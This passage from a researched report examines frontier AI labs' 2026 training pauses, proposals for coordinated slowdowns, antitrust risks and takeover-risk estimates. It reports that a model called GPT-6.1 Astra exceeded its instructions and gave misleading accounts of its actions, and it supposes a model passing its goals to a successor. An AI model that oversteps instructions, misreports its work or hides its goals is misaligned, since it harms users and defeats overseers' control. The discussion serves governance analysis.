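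Amodei argues that even six weeks is "substantial" in AI, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of the lead. This assumes that the rival keeps working at full speed and that Anthropic can't make up the time later, and both assumptions may be too pessimistic. During the delay, Anthropic can use the computing power for other research, and some of that work might shorten a later stage of training.

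The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even if all progress stopped for 42 days, another 42 days at double speed would bring the company to where it would have been at the old pace.

A training delay also affects the public slowly, if at all. Customers can keep using the existing Claude models while pretraining is on hold, and the next model may need months of further training and testing after pretraining. OpenAI's training pauses didn't stop it from launching products either. Its *Deployment safety* page lists another new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Axios reported in August that both companies were slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping.

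### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI played down the link between the attack on Hugging Face and its August measures. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached Critical, and The Next Web noted that the steps it took on 7 August followed the framework's existing rules. OpenAI would therefore probably have slowed Astra down even without the attack.

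The dates suggest that the two-week training pause had a different cause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as complete, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least three days before 7 August, when OpenAI says it determined that Astra might be Critical. Some staff may have suspected the result earlier, but OpenAI later wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its systems. The incident is the most likely cause of this pause, and it almost certainly caused the immediate halt to some research work.

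Government pressure may also have encouraged OpenAI to be careful with Astra. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models, with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer restricted versions after officials decided that its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI could reasonably have expected the same treatment for Astra, which was much better at hacking. By informing the White House and limiting access itself, OpenAI may have avoided a longer delay imposed by the government.

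GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety bar changing a release decision, because OpenAI had set a launch month and then cancelled the launch. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework would not by themselves have required the cancellation, because they measure what a model can do, and OpenAI objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. The attack on Hugging Face had led OpenAI to focus more on whether its models stayed within their instructions, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The attack may therefore have contributed to the decision two months later.

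OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it. Few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of what it did, and one that deleted a customer's files could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old when the company confirmed the cancellation. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold an unreliable model when it has a good one on the market, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI would do the same if a rival had just overtaken it.

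Anthropic's suspension of internet access followed directly from incidents found in its own tests. The reason for its delay to pretraining is less clear. Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause in February, and in November its policy did not clearly require a delay. Unless an unpublished internal rule required it, the company chose to wait when it could have gone ahead. That makes the decision more impressive as restraint, but it is weak evidence that warning shots work, because Amodei said that no particular incident was behind it.

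### Are the pauses marketing?

Some people suspect that these announcements are partly advertising. When a company pauses because its model might be too dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful. OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It published the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

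Some events of 2026 fit this suspicion. In August, OpenAI told the public that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without help. Less than four weeks later, it launched the model with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era". The company also cited its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", which was good publicity at a time when politicians and researchers were asking AI companies to slow down.

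Investors didn't seem to mind restraint. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the company's six-week delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile, so the rise may have had other causes. Anthropic had already sold its new shares in the stock market listing, so the higher price brought the company no extra cash, though it did raise the value of the shares its leaders and staff still held.

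Other details are hard to explain as marketing. A company that wanted to advertise GPT-6.1 Astra would not have called it deceptive. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, and the news about government websites embarrassed the company without making its models look especially impressive. The monitoring takes computing power that OpenAI could have used for research or sold to customers.

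The two motives can also coexist. A pause that brings good publicity still gives engineers two weeks to repair their systems. Publicity becomes a problem when a company announces a pause it would have taken anyway, or stops only work it doesn't mind stopping. An outsider could check for this by comparing the company's plans and computing records from before and after the announcement, though evaluators working inside the company could do so more easily.

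Anthropic's delay will be easier to judge in January. If safety work is behind schedule by then, the company would lose more of its lead by extending the delay, and the extension would attract much less attention than the first announcement did.

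## Attempts by rival companies to slow down together

When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, its rivals were free to carry on. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of restraint "burning a lead". A company that is ahead gives up some of its lead to spend more time on safety. It can do this alone, but a company three months ahead can wait only three months before it has to speed up again or let its rivals pass.

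If one company pauses and its rivals overtake it, the public may be no safer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to build. The new front-runner might also be less careful. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

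### Would rivals hold back if they trusted each other?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. In his example, two countries can rush to build superintelligence. Each believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

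To compare the choices, suppose a country values a world that it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a world in which neither rushed at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, either is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for each country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is to hold back or to rush. The outcome therefore depends on what each expects, and a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat can make cheating more likely.

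The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the countries hate each other enough. If a world led by the rival is worth nothing to a country, and a world in which neither rushed is worth 0.5, holding back together is worth 0.45 and each country rushes whatever the other does. With these figures, the dilemma arises when each country values its rival's victory at less than about a ninth of its own. Companies that sell similar products in the same country probably value each other's victory well above that level. But Carlsmith points out that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway and wouldn't want an agreement.

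### What a joint agreement has to contain

Companies can trust each other more easily if they know exactly what they have agreed to. They need a shared trigger for slowing down, a measurable limit, a way to check that everyone is keeping to it, and a consequence for breaking it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives the most detailed recent design. It assumes that the federal government would enforce the limit, though it suggests that companies could agree to some versions among themselves.

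#### The trigger

The AI Futures Project would start slowing companies down aggressively at about the point it calls "Automated Coder", when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all of them support trying out milder limits now.

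This trigger is hard to test, because no company is likely to fire all its engineers to find out whether AI has reached it. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI may have passed more dangerous points by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a narrower trigger three years earlier. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. This gives companies a reason to wait when there is evidence of a particular danger. But because one model's failure can hold up every company, a developer would have a strong reason not to look too hard for failures.

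#### The limit

The AI Futures Project offers four possible limits. It would start with the simplest and move to a better one, either the second or the third, as the government learned how to run them.

| Limit | Suggested rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can stockpile data for later training |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Gains most of its time early, when the danger is lower |
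| Older models only | AI research can use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Each company stays below about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Depends on assessors' judgement |

Under the second limit, a company could use only 5% of its computing power to make its models more capable. A company that had been using half would have to cut that share by 90%, but it could keep earning money from customers.

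The safety research has to be public because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that published a capability breakthrough would pay for all the computing and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to disguise it as safety research. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments if they had to publish them. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start the requirement at about 5%.

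The nine-month rule would have the most effect if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because each new model would have to wait before it could help build the next. It would also give outsiders time to use a model before its developer relied on it for research. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applies the same idea over a much shorter period.

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk would be best if assessors could measure risk well. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A limit on computing power would only slow the company down, while a cap on risk would encourage it to withdraw the model and fix the problem. A cap on risk would also reward companies for using safer methods, even expensive ones.

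The suggested cap would still allow a very high risk. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and thinks the cap might lower this to 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would reach about 42%. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. A monthly cap therefore does little to limit the total risk unless someone also limits how many months and companies it covers.

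#### Checking and punishing

Auditors with an employee's access would check how each company used its chips. A company could still get around the limits if, for example, it "served" an outside firm that used its models to produce training data and then sold the data back. To close loopholes like this, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors would also test internal models to see whether the limits were slowing progress.

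The AI Futures Project doesn't settle on a penalty, but suggests that protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the limits on computing power if penalties were harsh. The less likely cheating is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. For example, if cheating would earn a company $2 billion and auditors catch four cheats in five, a fine of more than $2.5 billion makes cheating unprofitable on average. If enforcement relies only on whistleblowers and they expose one cheat in five, the fine has to be more than $10 billion.

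Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could not impose large fines on each other without a contract that a court would enforce. Their main threat would be to start racing again. The AI Futures Project calls such an arrangement "very fragile" because one company could end it for everyone.

### What the companies offered in 2026

The companies had been moving towards joint restraint before the attack on Hugging Face became public. In June, according to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

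On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

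Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said it was too risky for any lab to "pull the brake alone". OpenAI endorsed the employees' open letter as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work.

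Pachocki went further in an essay called *An Alien Mind*, published by early September. Mowshowitz's commentary (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader interventions were required. OpenAI would itself decide when withholding was needed. Pachocki expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within a few years, and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

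Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. For common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, other companies in democratic countries would have to join, and governments would have to support the parts that were legally difficult. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies could keep training models under his proposal, but they should take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

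Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right" but offered nothing specific. Over the next few days, Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*) and said that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*).

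| | What they offered alone | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | No new limit | A slowdown or pause, if other frontier developers verifiably joined |
| Open letter, July | Nothing | Tools for pacing, developed with US government support |
| Pachocki, September | OpenAI would withhold further scaling "as needed" | Broader interventions, including international coordination |
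| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators and more safety work | Common standards, limits on the rate of progress and a global agreement |
| Altman, September | The same access for evaluators, and safety work without waiting for new laws | A federal framework with consistent safety requirements |
| Musk, September | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

A working agreement needs a shared trigger, a limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty. The companies had publicly agreed only on embedded evaluators, which cover part of the checking and slow a company down less than the other parts would.

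Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November, tested whether rivals would slow down too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions no rival that matched it, and none is publicly known to have done so by 5 December, only five days after the announcement. A company could have delayed a training run without telling anyone, but a secret delay would not reassure competitors. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year don't count as a match because the company made them to repair its own systems.

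### Why an agreement could be illegal

Suppose the three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread. With less bread on sale, they can all charge more. American antitrust law exists partly to prevent this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't consider its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

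Felstead explains that a joint pause looks a lot like the bakeries' agreement, because the companies would be promising not to develop or release products. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.
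- If the companies sign a formal pact to pause together, a court might find it illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers may not want to spend years in court finding out, because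 the company would have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

#### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or a new law before starting work.

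Both could be right about different kinds of work. OpenAI didn't need a waiver to let evaluators into its own offices. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on how fast to improve their models would be much riskier, and Amodei thought this kind of coordination would need government support.

On 18 September, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint, described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), rests almost entirely on public statements. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, making the agreement one "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company's joint work with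 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

The subscribers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object if a company slows down on its own, and Fortune adds that they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

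The subscribers' case looks weak on the evidence so far. Public statements that the industry should slow down are not an agreement to do it, and these statements set no date, speed or limit on any model. OpenAI launched two new models four days after the subscribers sued. Lehane's remark helps the subscribers more, because private talks could have covered more than the public statements did. A vague agreement is hard to prove, but it is also hard for the companies to rely on. If they made their plans specific enough to work, they would strengthen the next lawsuit.

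#### Guidance instead of an exemption

An antitrust exemption would solve the companies' legal problem but could harm their customers. Companies that are free to discuss the pace of development could also discuss prices, or use safety as an excuse to keep out a new competitor. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest a different structure for safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

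Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI labs. He argued in Lawfare in March that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could instead publish guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work.

Guidance would help most with joint testing and sharing information about dangers. It would give companies less protection for a joint pause, because it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain threshold would solve the problem more completely, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also provide the penalty that a private agreement lacks. In Europe, companies couldn't get a waiver,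 because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

When Amodei called for a slowdown, Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The subscribers' lead lawyer also objected that profit-making companies should not control AI safety through private agreements.

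Amodei's interest is a good reason to examine his proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Who benefits depends on the kind of limit. If a company is three months behind the leader, a rule that halves everyone's speed protects the leader, because the company will need six months to reach the leader's present level. A rule that stops everyone at that level lets the company catch up in three months. A leader that supports only the first kind of rule deserves more suspicion than one that would accept either.

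The AI Futures Project's limits on computing power would be the same percentages for every frontier company, which would make it harder for officials to favour one. But the companies with the most chips would still have the most left for research. A cap on risk could help a smaller company that found a safer method, though it would give assessors more room for favouritism.

### Will developers outside the agreement catch up?

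An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It reasons that China makes much of its progress by learning from American models and algorithms, and would have no new ones to copy if the United States stopped. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

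The year is only an estimate. A weakness of the plan to speed up is that American companies would be most likely to drop their limits when both countries' models were most dangerous. Without reliable information about Chinese progress, they could also drop the limits because of a rumour. The AI Futures Project replies more convincingly on theft, arguing that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead, since Chinese spies could erase the American lead anyway.

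### Would companies waste the extra time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known how to use it. Models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way. He compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers would learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

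This is plausible, but the companies could also spend the time on products. The AI Futures Project's requirement to spend a quarter of computing power on published safety research would make that harder, but it couldn't guarantee useful results, since a company could meet it by publishing poor research.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. A fixed limit on computing power provides most of its extra time while models are relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research themselves. A pause can even add to the danger if companies stockpile unused chips and then use them all for training when the agreement ends. Progress that would have taken a year might then happen in a few months.

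### Is slowing down enough?

Some critics think companies should stop building more powerful AI altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and Mowshowitz calls even the highest standards in Amodei's "race to the top" "woefully inadequate". The AI Futures Project's own figures give these critics some support. A plan that lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40% could be well worth adopting, but few people would accept the remaining 40% risk.

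In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe they couldn't. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether another year or two of safety research would be enough. If so, a permanent halt would give up AI's benefits for little gain, but if making AI safe takes decades, a slowdown would only postpone the disaster.

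Carlsmith argues that if there are realistic cases in which people survive only by holding AI back, then ruling that out means planning "to die" in those cases. He wants governments to build the means to slow or stop development before they know whether they will need them. He thinks that rules within one country are the most realistic kind of restraint, because a national government can already force companies to follow them. He would ban dangerous development unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

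Carlsmith is less hopeful about restraint between countries, since no world government exists to enforce it and he isn't sure one would be desirable. However, training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers, and governments can count and control those chips. Treaties on chemical weapons and international nuclear inspections also show that rivals can sometimes check on each other. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives, so he doesn't treat today's politics as a fixed limit.

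Even a feasible plan could do more harm than good. Carlsmith worries most about international schemes that put AI in the hands of a few people, and about letting authoritarian governments gain an advantage. A total ban might also stop the alignment research that the extra time was meant for, and a badly run slowdown could turn the public against later ones. He would therefore judge each plan separately, and accepts that the available ones might not be worth adopting even if misaligned AI remained a significant danger. He also opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for restraint, because an agreement might fail or last only a few months, and researchers would then need to have made some progress.
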